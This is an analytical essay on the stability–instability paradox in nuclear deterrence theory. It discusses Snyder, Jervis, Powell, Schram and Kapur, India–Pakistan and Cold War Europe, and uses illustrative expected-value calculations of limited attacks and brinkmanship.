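# The stability–instability paradox and conventional coercion under mutual nuclear deterrence

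## What the paradox claims and the terms it uses

The stability–instability paradox is an argument in international relations theory. It holds that states able to destroy each other with nuclear weapons become less likely to fight an all-out war and, because of that, more likely to fight smaller ones. India and Pakistan are a common example. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and some strategists on each side expected the weapons to bring peace. K. Sundarji, a former chief of the Indian army, had predicted in 1995 that a minimal deterrent on both sides would make conventional war (war without nuclear weapons) less likely. A year after the tests, the two countries were fighting in the mountains above Kargil, in divided Kashmir.

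An Indian government committee later considered whether the tests had ruled out a major conventional war. It concluded, in a passage Krepon quotes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, that the tests had left room for fighting up to a certain threshold and that Pakistan had exploited this margin. Krepon reads this as a partial acknowledgement that the paradox applies to South Asia. The sequence of events does not settle whether it does. Kurita notes in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* that some critics point out that Pakistan had waged low-intensity conflict against India since long before it had the bomb. Krepon adds that new nuclear powers find it difficult to build forces that would survive an attack, and the paradox in its usual form assumes such forces.

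### Deterrence, coercion and nuclear stalemate

Deterring a state means keeping it from acting by confronting it with losses that might outweigh its gains. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) published a similar definition that covers both open and implied threats. Its example of an open threat was Robert McNamara's statement, as American defence secretary, that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy its targets in the Soviet Union. Its example of an implied threat was the announcement that the United States would "fight" for its rights in Berlin.

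Coercion means using threats or limited force to make a state do something, stop doing it or refrain from it. Deterrence is coercion meant to make a state refrain from acting. One arsenal can serve several of these purposes. A government may keep nuclear weapons to deter an invasion and then find that they also protect it while it seizes a strip of territory or presses a neighbour for concessions.

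McNamara was describing a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating effect after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that owning nuclear weapons does not by itself give a state this ability. He examined a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Even if the defender spread the bombers over ten sites and put each one in a very strong shelter, Wohlstetter put the chance that any one of them would survive the attack at around one in a million. Survival was one of six hurdles he listed. The force also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, and leaders had to be able to decide on retaliation and pass on the order. The weapons had to reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy targets that the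 enemy might have dispersed, reinforced or evacuated.

Two rivals are in a nuclear stalemate when both have a secure second strike, meaning that each can still devastate the other after being struck first. Their arsenals need not be equal. Many authors call this condition mutual vulnerability or mutual assured destruction. Kurita explains why American strategists came to regard it as desirable. In the 1950s and 1960s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack and planned to strike at once if they thought one was coming, so a false alarm could have started the war that each was trying to avoid. If a first strike cannot save a country from retaliation, its leaders have no reason to hurry and less reason to suspect that the other side will.

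This is the "stability" in the paradox's name, and the "instability" is the likelihood of fighting below the nuclear level. Governments sometimes use the words more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that Russian usage of "strategic stability" also covers imbalances in conventional forces. Under a definition that broad, the paradox would disappear, because a conventional war between nuclear powers would itself count as a failure of strategic stability. The argument makes sense only if one measures stability at the nuclear level separately from peace in general.

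A limited war is one in which both sides hold back part of their power, above all their nuclear weapons. The encyclopedia article *Limited War* defines it broadly as a war in which the belligerents seek far less than the other's complete submission, use much less than their total resources and finish by bargaining. It also gives a narrower definition, a local war without nuclear weapons. A war in which one side fires two or three nuclear weapons and keeps the rest in reserve could be limited only under the broad definition. The article adds that a war may be limited for one belligerent and close to total for another. Many wars between a great power and a small neighbour fit this description.

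Small neighbours enter the paradox through extended deterrence, a nuclear power's threat to fight for another state if someone attacks it. The protecting state is the patron, and the non-nuclear state that relies on it is the client. A treaty may bind the patron, as the NATO treaty bound the United States to West Germany. Without one, the client can only expect help. Kurita suggests that a nuclear power with weaker conventional forces, if it wants to change the status quo, may find it safer to attack a marginal partner of its rival than a treaty ally or the rival itself.

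### Liddell Hart, Snyder and Jervis

The idea predates the work usually cited for it. B. H. Liddell Hart, a British military writer, argued that to the extent that the hydrogen bomb makes full-scale war less likely, it "increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Secondary sources disagree about the date. Krepon, Johnson (2024) in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, and most discussions that quote the sentence in full give 1954.

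That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Johnson cites Krepon's essay in his next footnote and authors may have copied the date from one another. Kroenig and Trager give 1956 in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2015). The confusion probably comes from Liddell Hart's book *Deterrent or Defence* (1960), which contains the sentence on page 23. The book reprints three essays, from 1952, 1954 and 1956, according to Max Beloff's review in The Spectator, *Former Weapons* (1960). The 1954 date is better supported, because Krepon ties the quoted sentence to that year, whereas Kroenig and Trager give a year without a quotation.

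According to Beloff's summary, Liddell Hart thought that nuclear weapons would become less likely to be used as they grew more numerous and more horrifying, and that they would then fail to deter a country that used conventional arms or subversion. He wanted larger conventional forces to address this problem.

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, gave the argument its standard form in "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". He used "balance of terror" to mean the nuclear balance between the superpowers. The more stable it was, he wrote, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence". His reason was that if neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and both knew it, they would be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war, and about the limited use of nuclear weapons". Kroenig and Trager point out that Snyder did not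 use the name "stability–instability paradox". He was writing about Cold War Europe, where Western strategists relied on American nuclear threats to offset what they saw as the Soviet bloc's stronger conventional forces.

Snyder's essay appeared in 1965 in *The Balance of Power*, edited by Paul Seabury. Johnson calls it a 1961 essay in his text but gives 1965 in his first footnote, and Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, also cites the 1965 volume. Snyder's book *Deterrence and Defense* is from 1961. Krepon quotes a related remark from it, that the Soviet Union could still undertake "a range of minor ventures" with impunity, despite some probability of American retaliation. Snyder also wrote an article, "Balance of Power in the Missile Age", for *A New Balance of Power?*, an issue of the Journal of International Affairs that the journal's *Glenn H. Snyder* page dates to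 1960–61. Anyone who cites "Snyder 1961" for the famous sentence has probably confused two of these works.

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, restated the argument in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). If the military balance is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war, he wrote, "it will become less stable at lower levels of violence". Jervis accepted the logic but doubted how far it described real crises. According to Johnson, Jervis thought nobody could take the stabilising effect of a nuclear stalemate for granted, because governments fighting a small war might lose control of it.

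Snyder had already seen part of this difficulty. Johnson quotes a passage in which he listed events that could upset the nuclear balance from below, among them a limited conventional war "which one is in danger of losing" and a limited nuclear strike by the opponent. Any of these, Snyder argued, might drastically raise the cost and risk of not striking first. (Johnson's footnote credits the passage to Jervis, apparently by mistake: his text names Snyder, and the page number falls within Snyder's essay.)

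The reasoning behind that passage is roughly that, in peacetime, a government in a nuclear stalemate sees peace as plainly better than a first strike. If it is losing a limited war, or has already suffered a nuclear strike, its leaders may come to believe that a full nuclear attack is on the way. They then compare striking first with waiting to be attacked, and a first strike that destroyed even part of the enemy's force might look less terrible. The enemy's leaders can reason the same way and may decide to strike sooner. A stable nuclear balance can therefore make governments more willing to start a limited war because it seems safe, but that stability can be damaged if the war goes badly.

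### Three claims under one name

Kurita complains that scholars have never agreed on a definition of the paradox, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "instability", which can mean more small clashes between the two nuclear powers, more attacks on third states, or more readiness for limited nuclear use. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Snyder's original sentence mentions both conventional war and limited nuclear use, and his discussion of Europe also involves third states. Later writers have sometimes quoted him in ways that narrow his meaning. Johnson's version of the sentence omits the words about conventional war without marking the omission, so Snyder appears to be writing only about limited nuclear use.

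The claim about small clashes is most naturally tested against records of disputes between nuclear-armed states. Kroenig and Trager, in their draft paper, looked only at pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons and examined whether disputes were more common when the nuclear balance between them was stable. Their data contain 46 disputes between 1950 and 1992, ranging from threats and shows of force to wars. In their basic measure, a pair counts as stable if each state can deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. This requirement is much weaker than Wohlstetter's, since a state with only his ten doomed bombers could meet it if they had the range. Kroenig and Trager therefore add other measures, including whether either side holds more than 75% of the pair's warheads.

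Such a count is of little use for studying attacks on third states. If a nuclear power invades a non-nuclear neighbour, the invasion enters the record of its disputes with a nuclear rival only if that rival gets involved. The evidence has to show which of the rival's clients and would-be clients the attacker attacked, which it left alone, and whether its leaders thought the rival would fight for them. India and Pakistan cannot provide this evidence because, as Kapur observes, neither tries to extend nuclear deterrence to a third party. Cold War Europe can, but the evidence is hard to interpret. The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, and Kurita notes that scholars still dispute whether Moscow wanted to. American nuclear threats may have kept some of their force despite the stalemate, or there may have been no planned attack for them to prevent.

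The same problem affects the claim about small clashes. Snyder wrote that states would be less *inhibited*, which describes their restraint rather than how often they fight. A government that wants nothing from its neighbour will not attack just because attacking has become safer, and one with a long-standing grievance may have attacked anyway. A rise in clashes supports the paradox only if no other cause, such as a new territorial quarrel, explains it better. Internal records of what leaders feared, and of what they thought their own nuclear weapons allowed them to do, are therefore useful evidence. They may also help to show why a stalemate would loosen restraint. Scholars disagree about whether smaller attacks are attractive because neither side will let them become nuclear (the red-line model) or because they might become nuclear (the brinkmanship model).

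No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers studying limited nuclear use have to rely on doctrine, deployments, exercises and what leaders said in crises. For example, Kurita describes a school of Western strategists during the Cold War who accepted the nuclear stalemate and called for a range of small, calibrated nuclear options to stop a conventional invasion. Their proposals influenced official strategy, which shows that a stalemate can lead planners to prepare for limited nuclear use, but a president may still refuse to carry out such a plan.

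Authors also differ about what causes the instability. Kroenig and Trager distinguish the standard version of the paradox, which concerns the stability of the nuclear balance, from related ideas about what happens when states enlarge their arsenals or first acquire nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, this distinction affects which dates to compare. Both are thought to have had usable nuclear weapons by the late 1980s, and both tested in 1998, but Krepon, writing several years after Kargil, still did not consider either fully assured of a secure second strike. A study comparing the years before and after the 1998 tests therefore measures the effect of openly declaring an arsenal, and may miss a real effect of nuclear stalemate.

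## How nuclear stalemate could make smaller attacks more attractive

A government that wants to seize a strip of its neighbour's territory has to guess whether the neighbour will fight only for the strip or send its whole army across the border. If both countries have nuclear weapons, a counter-invasion could end in a war that destroys them both, which gives the neighbour a reason to keep its response small. Most supporters of the paradox accept this, but they disagree about how much nuclear danger the original attack creates and whether that danger discourages the attacker or helps it.

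Kapur found this disagreement throughout the literature on India and Pakistan. Writing about the same paradox, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, two American political scientists, linked the violence there to a lack of nuclear danger, whereas Šumit Ganguly and Lowell Dittmer attributed it to the fear of escalation. In 2017 Christopher Watterson sorted the competing explanations into a red-line model and a brinkmanship model, and Johnson builds on his distinction.

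### The red-line model

In the red-line model, each government knows that neither can gain from starting a nuclear war. An attacker can therefore pursue a limited objective with some confidence, as long as it avoids anything the victim would use nuclear weapons to prevent. The victim can fight back locally, but a full-scale invasion of the attacker's territory would bring both countries close to considering nuclear use. This makes the victim less likely to invade, so the attacker has less to fear than it would if neither country had nuclear weapons.

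Kapur quotes Waltz as writing that "the impossibility of fighting at high levels" creates the possibility of fighting at low ones. In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park calls the upper limit on fighting a "strategic ceiling" and the room beneath it an "opportunistic space", where intense conventional fighting can continue without fear of total war. Park extends the idea to wars involving non-nuclear states whose nuclear-armed allies deter each other.

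The model predicts that a limited attack carries a negligible risk of all-out nuclear war. If nuclear weapons do not affect fighting below the nuclear threshold, the side with the stronger conventional forces should usually win. The most likely attacker is therefore a state that wants to change the status quo and expects to win a conventional fight. The model also predicts that the victim will resist with conventional forces and feel fairly safe doing so, because mutual deterrence protects both sides from nuclear escalation. The victim should still stop before it threatens the attacker's survival.

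### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers serve only to show how the parts of the argument fit together. An attacker's expected gain is

pV − c − eW − rN

where

- p is the chance of winning the limited fight and V is the value of the prize,
- c is the cost of the limited fight,
- e is the chance that the victim responds with large-scale conventional retaliation and W is what that would cost the attacker,
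- r is the chance of nuclear war and N is its cost.

Suppose that p = 0.5, V = 100, c = 20, W = 200 and N = 10,000. If neither country has nuclear weapons, r is zero, and the attacker might put the chance of large-scale retaliation at 50%. Its expected gain is

0.5 × 100 − 20 − 0.5 × 200 = −70

and it stays at home. Under a nuclear stalemate the victim is more cautious, and e falls to 10%. If r is still zero, as the red-line model roughly assumes, the expected gain is

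0.5 × 100 − 20 − 0.1 × 200 = +10

and the attack pays. The attacker's army is no stronger than before and the prize is worth no more. The whole change comes from the victim's greater reluctance to retaliate on a large scale.

If r is above zero, the gain under stalemate is 10 − 10,000r. This gain is positive only if r is below 0.1%, but it is better than the −70 of the non-nuclear case as long as r is below 0.8%. When r is between 0.1% and 0.8%, nuclear weapons make the attack more attractive than it would be without them, but this attacker would still lose by attacking.

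The range between 0.1% and 0.8% matters because some governments value the same prize more than others do. At a nuclear risk of 0.5%, an attacker that values the prize at 100 can expect to lose 40. One that values it at 200 can expect to gain 10, whereas without nuclear weapons it would have expected to lose 20. Across many pairs of countries, a stalemate could therefore lead to more attacks even if it left most governments unwilling to attack. Above 0.8%, nuclear weapons discourage the small attack as well as the large one, so the paradox no longer holds.

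These percentages depend heavily on N, the loss from nuclear war. If N were 100,000 instead of 10,000, the thresholds would fall to 0.01% and 0.08%. In general, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation has to fall by more than the expected loss from nuclear war, rN. In the example it falls by 0.4 × 200 = 80, so the condition is 80 > rN. Critics of the paradox can argue that victims of small attacks are not much more cautious under a stalemate, or that even a small chance of nuclear war outweighs any benefit to the attacker from less likely retaliation.

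### The brinkmanship model

In the brinkmanship model, the risk of escalation to nuclear war, r, is well above zero, and the attacker makes use of it. A state in a nuclear stalemate cannot plausibly threaten an all-out nuclear attack over a strip of territory, because it would be destroyed in return, but it can plausibly start a confrontation that might get out of hand. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state making the threat does not have to convince anyone that it would choose nuclear war. It mobilises troops, raises the alert level of its forces or begins a small war. This endangers both sides, and the opponent can end the danger by giving way.

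A limited attack can therefore be useful for more than the ground it captures. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a main consequence of limited war, and potentially its purpose, "is to raise the risk of larger war". Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) uses this passage as the starting point for a mathematical model of such wars.

The outcome of a contest like this depends on each side's tolerable risk, the highest chance of nuclear war at which it still prefers fighting to giving way. As a rough illustration, suppose that whichever side holds out is certain to keep the territory unless nuclear war breaks out first, and that both sides put the harm of nuclear war at 10,000. An attacker that values the territory at 100 will accept a risk of up to about 1%, and a victim that values it at 50 will accept about 0.5%. If the attacker's moves push the risk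 to 0.7%, the victim should give way, even if it has the better army. If the victim instead values the territory at 150, it can push the risk to 1.2% and make the attacker withdraw.

The brinkmanship model leads to different predictions. In this model, Johnson explains, every limited attack carries some risk of nuclear escalation that neither side can remove. The most likely attacker is a state that cares more about the prize than its opponent does, or believes it does. That state may have the weaker army. A victim that will tolerate little risk makes concessions. A more determined victim may raise the risk itself, hoping the attacker will back down, which makes the crisis more dangerous before either side yields.

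The model is vague about how a crisis gets out of control. *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, a critical article on such models, points out this gap in Schelling's account and notes that in some later models an impersonal player called "Nature" decides whether war breaks out, so no leader ever chooses it. The gap is serious because a leader who wants to use risk as a weapon has to judge how much risk each move creates. Schram suggests several possible mechanisms. A warning system might produce a false alarm that officers take more seriously because a war is under way. A local commander might go further than the government intended. Attacks on communications might leave one side afraid that it is losing its ability to retaliate.

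The two models are unlikely to both be right about the same crisis, since nuclear risk is negligible in one and the source of the attacker's leverage in the other. However, each may be right about different crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) places both among four types of nuclear crisis, distinguished by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

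### Can a stalemate make small wars safe?

Jervis doubted that governments can keep control of a small war, which counts against the red-line model. In passages Johnson quotes, Jervis wrote that the stabilising effect of a nuclear stalemate, "although not trivial, is not so powerful". A government that starts a small war may face very serious consequences from "a chain of actions that cannot be entirely foreseen or controlled". Leaders tend to see their own troop movements as reasonable and an opponent's as hostile, so each side may believe it is showing more restraint than the other while the fighting grows.

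If Jervis is right, nuclear stalemate does not make smaller attacks safe. The prospect of mutual destruction should deter a small war as well as an all-out one, because the small war might escalate. This would remove the paradox's reason for expecting stalemate to encourage smaller attacks.

Defenders of the paradox can reply that the attacker does not need complete safety. In the worked example, an attack with a 0.05% chance of nuclear war still has an expected gain of 5. Jervis's argument shows that r, the chance of nuclear war, is above zero, but the case against attacking depends on how large it is. A government that badly wants a piece of territory may knowingly accept a small chance of catastrophe.

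The arithmetic in this reply is sound, but no general staff can tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.5%, and in the example that difference turns a gain of 5 into a loss of 40. Kapur points out that a decision to attack depends on how likely leaders believe escalation to be, and that their beliefs can change. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in a study of American deterrence that Johnson cites, found that an important cause of its failures was the attacker's belief that it could control the risks. Overconfident leaders would behave much as the red-line model predicts even if the world worked as Jervis described, so the paradox could correctly predict what states do while understating the danger.

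The risk of nuclear war also accumulates over repeated limited attacks. If each attack has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one of a hundred attacks does so is about 9.5%. A government that considers each attack separately may never notice this cumulative risk.

Jervis also doubted that better control over weapons would help. He compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He argued that better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to create the same amount of fear. Similarly, a state that reduces its chance of an accidental launch may have to take more provocative steps to frighten its opponent. Under the red-line model, nobody is trying to create fear of an accident, so better control should make accidents rarer.

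### Powell's trade-off between force and risk

In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) models a crisis in which the challenger decides how much military power to use. More force improves its chances on the battlefield but increases the danger of nuclear war, a trade-off leaders seem to have faced in some real crises. Standard accounts of brinkmanship give the balance of military strength almost no role, since each side wins by bearing more risk. Powell argues that this result is largely built in by assumption.

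Powell calls the nuclear balance less stable when additional force brings a larger increase in nuclear risk. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The prize is again worth 100, and nuclear war is a loss of 10,000. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out conventional retaliation, losses from the fighting and any uncertainty about the defender's resolve, although resolve is central to Powell's own model.

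| Size of attack | Chance of winning | Nuclear risk, stable balance | Expected gain | Nuclear risk, unstable balance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.05% | 25 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.1% | 50 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Large | 90% | 0.2% | 70 | 1.2% | −30 |

The challenger does best with a large attack if the nuclear balance is stable, but with a small one if it is unstable, because a large attack then becomes too dangerous. Similarly, in Powell's full model, a less stable nuclear balance makes highly violent conflict less likely and less violent conflict more likely.

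Powell presents this as a formal version of the stability–instability paradox, yet it seems to reverse Snyder's prediction that *greater* nuclear stability would bring more violence below the nuclear level. The apparent contradiction comes partly from grouping all non-nuclear fighting together. A Soviet invasion of West Germany and a raid on a mountain post would both have been conventional attacks, but they belong in different rows of the table. Nuclear stability makes the invasion safer for the invader, as Snyder feared, while instability makes it too risky and leaves the raid as the best remaining option.

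Another of Powell's main results is that the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side, meaning the side more willing to keep running risks instead of giving way. A large attack creates a great deal of danger, which helps the challenger only if it makes the defender back down. If the defender will probably hold on, the challenger will probably have to endure that danger too.

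A weak but resolute state can take advantage of this trade-off. It cannot match its opponent's army, but it can make using that army more dangerous, for example by placing nuclear weapons near the front or authorizing local commanders to fire them. Either step gives a stronger opponent reason to leave part of its army out of the fight. The stronger state wants to keep a conventional war separate from nuclear escalation so that its advantage in troops and aircraft counts. Powell says that his analysis helps explain why states choose different nuclear doctrines and force postures, and these opposed incentives could be part of that explanation. But the weak state's measures also make a nuclear accident more likely in any war that does break out.

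A challenger facing the same trade-off may look for a kind of force that achieves a lot without adding much risk. The 2025 article *Threading the Needle* argues that a conventional threat can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if the challenger has an "effective limited conventional option" and one further condition is met. Such an option has to succeed militarily without escalating the conflict further than the challenger wants. By this account, conventional forces can threaten a specific, limited defeat in a nuclear crisis, as well as raise the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

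### Short wars and long ones

Powell's results generally favour restraint. Schram models the risk differently and thinks that nuclear danger can also make an attacker more aggressive. In his model, the risk accumulates as a war goes on, because a longer war allows more opportunities for a false alarm or a disastrous mistake. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, so an even war is more dangerous than a lopsided one.

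He represents this with two rates. One, n, is the rate at which the war turns nuclear per unit of time. The other is the rate at which it ends conventionally, α/[p(1 − p)], where α is a constant and p, in his notation, is the *defender's* chance of winning. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is the nuclear rate divided by the sum of the two:

n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)])

With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.008 for n, an even war has a p(1 − p) of 0.25, a conventional rate of 4, and about a 0.2% chance of a nuclear exchange. If the defender has a 10% chance of winning, p(1 − p) is 0.09, the conventional rate is about 11, and the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to about 0.07%.

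Putting these figures into the attacker's formula from the worked example changes the decision. In the even war, the attacker's expected gain is 50 − 20 − 20 − 20 = −10. With enough force for a 90% chance of winning, the expected gain is 90 − 20 − 20 − 7, or about +43. This assumes that the additional force costs nothing and does not provoke more retaliation. Both assumptions favor the attacker, but the combined losses from the two would have to reach about 43 to eliminate the gain.

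Schram uses this logic to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 quickly and with overwhelming force, despite the possibility of Western intervention. The explanation is plausible, but a government facing a revolt in its sphere of influence also has non-nuclear reasons to act quickly. Schram's model differs from Powell's in whether nuclear risk grows mainly with the amount of force, which would make a massive opening attack dangerous, or with the length of the war, which would make one comparatively safe. Schram does not model the possibility that a heavier first attack or faster decisions raise the risk, leaving it to future research.

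His model also shows that nuclear danger can weaken a defender. When deterrence depends on how much harm the attacker expects from a war, a higher nuclear risk adds to that harm, and the defender can manage with smaller conventional forces. But the same risk makes fighting less attractive to the defender, so if deterrence depends on whether the defender would fight at all, it needs larger forces to remain willing to resist. Greater nuclear instability can therefore make deterrence fail more often.

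### Kapur's argument about the weaker side

Kapur makes a related claim about India and Pakistan. He defines strategic stability as a low probability that a conventional war will become nuclear. Under the standard paradox, this stability encourages aggression. Kapur argues that this holds only if the revisionist state, the one that wants to change the territorial status quo, also has the stronger conventional forces. NATO saw the Soviet Union this way during the Cold War. If Soviet leaders had been confident that a war in Europe would stay conventional, they could have expected to win it.

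The United States responded by trying to make nuclear escalation more likely if the Soviet Union attacked. According to *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, advocates of this approach spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a global nuclear one and avoided the word "destabilize."

Kapur argues that in South Asia the weaker side is the revisionist one. Pakistan wants to take territory in Kashmir from India, while India would accept a permanent division along the existing line. Pakistan might be able to match India for the first few weeks of a war, but India's greater resources would decide a long one. If both governments were sure that a war would stay conventional, India could answer a Pakistani incursion with a full-scale offensive, and Pakistan would have good reason not to provoke one.

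A real danger of escalation makes a limited attack more attractive to Pakistan. Its leaders can start a fight that is unlikely to turn nuclear at once, leaving India to choose between a restrained response and a full-scale war that might well turn nuclear. Fear of nuclear war may also bring in outside governments, which could press for a better settlement than Pakistan could get on its own. Kapur concludes that the danger of escalation emboldens a weaker state that wants to change the status quo, because it restrains the stronger state it attacks. This argument does not establish whether Pakistani leaders reasoned this way before Kargil.

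The worked example can show how the risk of nuclear war might help an attacker that would also face that risk. Let q be the chance that a full-scale conventional war turns nuclear, and suppose that nuclear war can start only that way, so that r = e × q. Suppose also that the victim values full-scale retaliation at 100 and nuclear war at −10,000. A rational victim then does not retaliate at full scale if q exceeds 1%. In the table, the other values are the same as in the earlier example, and there is a 2% chance that the victim retaliates anyway, out of anger or misjudgement.

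| Chance that full-scale war turns nuclear (q) | Chance of full-scale retaliation (e) | Overall nuclear risk (r) | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | −75 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.04% | +22 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.4% | −14 |

When q rises from 0.1% to 2%, a full-scale war becomes twenty times as likely to turn nuclear, but the attacker's overall nuclear risk falls slightly because the victim is much less likely to start such a war. The attack, clearly a mistake at 0.1%, becomes worthwhile at 2%. At 20%, it is no longer worthwhile because even the small remaining chance of retaliation is too dangerous.

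Kapur also says that danger encourages aggression only up to a point, but for a different reason. He argues that even a limited attack would be too risky to try if it were likely to cause immediate nuclear use. He thinks the strategic situation is only part of the explanation, and that the Pakistani army's organisational biases also contributed to poor decisions.

The table also shows a problem with the red-line model. The victim is supposed to refrain from large-scale retaliation because it fears nuclear war, so q must be high enough to deter it. But the attacker is supposed to be safe because r is close to zero. Both can be true only if the victim almost never retaliates on a large scale, or if both sides know where the threshold lies and the victim can respond forcefully without crossing it.

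Kapur presents his argument as rejecting the paradox for South Asia, but a supporter of the brinkmanship model could count the same behaviour as an example of the paradox. The dispute is partly about definitions, because two countries can be in a nuclear stalemate and still face a real chance that a conventional war between them would turn nuclear. Kapur would call that relationship unstable, while someone who considers only whether the arsenals would survive an attack would call it stable.

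The practical disagreement is harder to resolve because the same safety measure could have opposite effects in different regions. Suppose two rivals improve control of their nuclear weapons enough that both expect any conventional war to stay conventional. By Kapur's logic, attacking would become safer for a revisionist state with the stronger army but more dangerous for one with the weaker army, because its victim could now retaliate with full conventional force.

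## How mutual deterrence weakens a promise to defend an ally

A country without nuclear weapons cannot threaten an attacker with nuclear war, so it depends on a patron's willingness to risk one. A nuclear stalemate gives the patron a strong reason to stay out. Kurita writes that Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse complained near the end of the Cold War that Western strategists had looked only at the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. A stable balance between the two countries would make it harder for NATO to deter an attack on Western Europe.

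### The three-player sequence

Suppose one nuclear power, the leader, is militarily stronger than its rival, the patron, and wants territory or concessions from the patron's client. The leader moves first, with a demand or a limited attack. The patron then decides whether to fight for the client or leave it to get the best terms it can. If the patron fights, the leader decides whether to continue or withdraw.

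Each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do next, so it is easiest to start with the last choice and work backwards. The leader will go on if the prize is worth the danger of fighting the patron. A patron that expects this must decide whether to accept the same danger to defend the client's territory. If it is unwilling, the leader can probably guess this and make its demand with little fear. The client may then give way without fighting, so the episode may never appear in a list of wars.

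In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that a threat to defend the homeland is believable even if nobody states it, but that a government has to work to make its threats to defend places abroad believable. He called this division at the national border a very tentative approximation.

A country facing conquest may lose its government and its independence whether or not it fires its nuclear weapons, so it has less to lose by firing them. But if the invader conquers a client and goes no further, the patron's cities are still intact, and a nuclear strike on the invader would endanger them. Charles de Gaulle raised this problem in 1961 when he asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. Arms Control Wonk (2017) similarly argues that vengeance alone might move a government to answer a nuclear attack on its own country,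 but that a promise to use strategic nuclear weapons against a limited conventional attack on a peripheral interest is much harder to make credible.

A threat can still work even if carrying it out would be disastrous for the state that makes it. Schelling compared this to a pedestrian who crosses a busy street against the lights. The pedestrian would be hurt far more than a truck driver in a collision, but the driver brakes if he believes the pedestrian will not jump back. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also argues that a credible threat need not hurt the opponent more than the state that carries it out, contrary to a common claim. The patron's difficulty is convincing the opposing leader that it will carry out its threat despite the harm to itself.

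### Each side's tolerable risk

The earlier worked example can be extended to three players, again with invented numbers. This version leaves out large-scale conventional retaliation, so the leader's expected gain from fighting the patron is pV − c − rN. That is positive as long as r, the chance of nuclear war, stays below

(pV − c)/N

which is the leader's tolerable risk. The patron has a chance q = 1 − p of saving the client. If the client is worth S to the patron and fighting costs it k, the patron's tolerable risk is

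(qS − k)/N

If p and q are both 0.5, V and S are both 100, c and k are both 20, and N is 10,000, each side's tolerable risk is (50 − 20)/10,000, or 0.3%. If the client is worth only 50 to the patron, the patron's tolerable risk falls to (25 − 20)/10,000, or 0.05%. Halving the client's value cuts the patron's tolerable risk to a sixth because its expected gain falls from 50 to 25 while its losses from fighting stay at 20. The same patron would accept a risk of almost 20% for its own homeland, which it might value at 4,000.

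The stalemate affects N, which can differ between the two sides. In an earlier period, when the leader has few weapons that can reach the patron, the patron might lose only 1,000 in a nuclear war. A patron that values its client at 50 could then accept a risk of 5/1,000, or 0.5%, which is more than the leader's 0.3%. As the leader's arsenal grows and the patron's N rises to 10,000, the patron's tolerable risk drops to 0.05%. The patron, once willing to run more risk than the leader, will now run much less, even though the treaty, the local armies and the client's value have not changed.

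As in the brinkmanship model, the side that can tolerate more risk should prevail, because either side can stop at any time. Once the risk passes 0.05%, the patron would rather give way, and a patron that foresees this will avoid the losses by staying out from the start. If both sides can tolerate a 0.3% risk, the calculation does not determine which will prevail, and each government may continue, hoping the other will stop first.

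The prediction also fails if the patron can take a single irreversible step that pushes the risk above 0.3%. The leader then has the last chance to avoid the danger and should withdraw, despite caring more about the outcome.

This calculation gives conventional strength a direct role, unlike the standard accounts of brinkmanship that Powell criticised. If the client is worth 100 to the patron and the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, the leader's tolerable risk goes up to 0.5% and the patron's falls to 0.1%. A better army makes the leader more willing to run nuclear risks because the leader has more to gain.

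### Bluffing, misperception and domestic politics

The leader cannot observe S directly. A patron that values its client at 50 has reason to claim that the figure is 200, as does a patron that really values it at 200. Suppose the leader would gain 100 if the patron stayed out, but would have to back down and lose 40 in prestige if the patron proved resolute. Pressing the client is then worthwhile if the leader sees more than about a 29% chance that the patron is bluffing. The leader can therefore have reason to challenge a promise even when it is probably sincere.

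The economist Daniel Ellsberg addressed this difficulty in a March 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). He argued that threats are inherently hard to believe because carrying out a threat usually harms the one who makes it. He listed four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will lose if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought that logic could not settle which threats would succeed, because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

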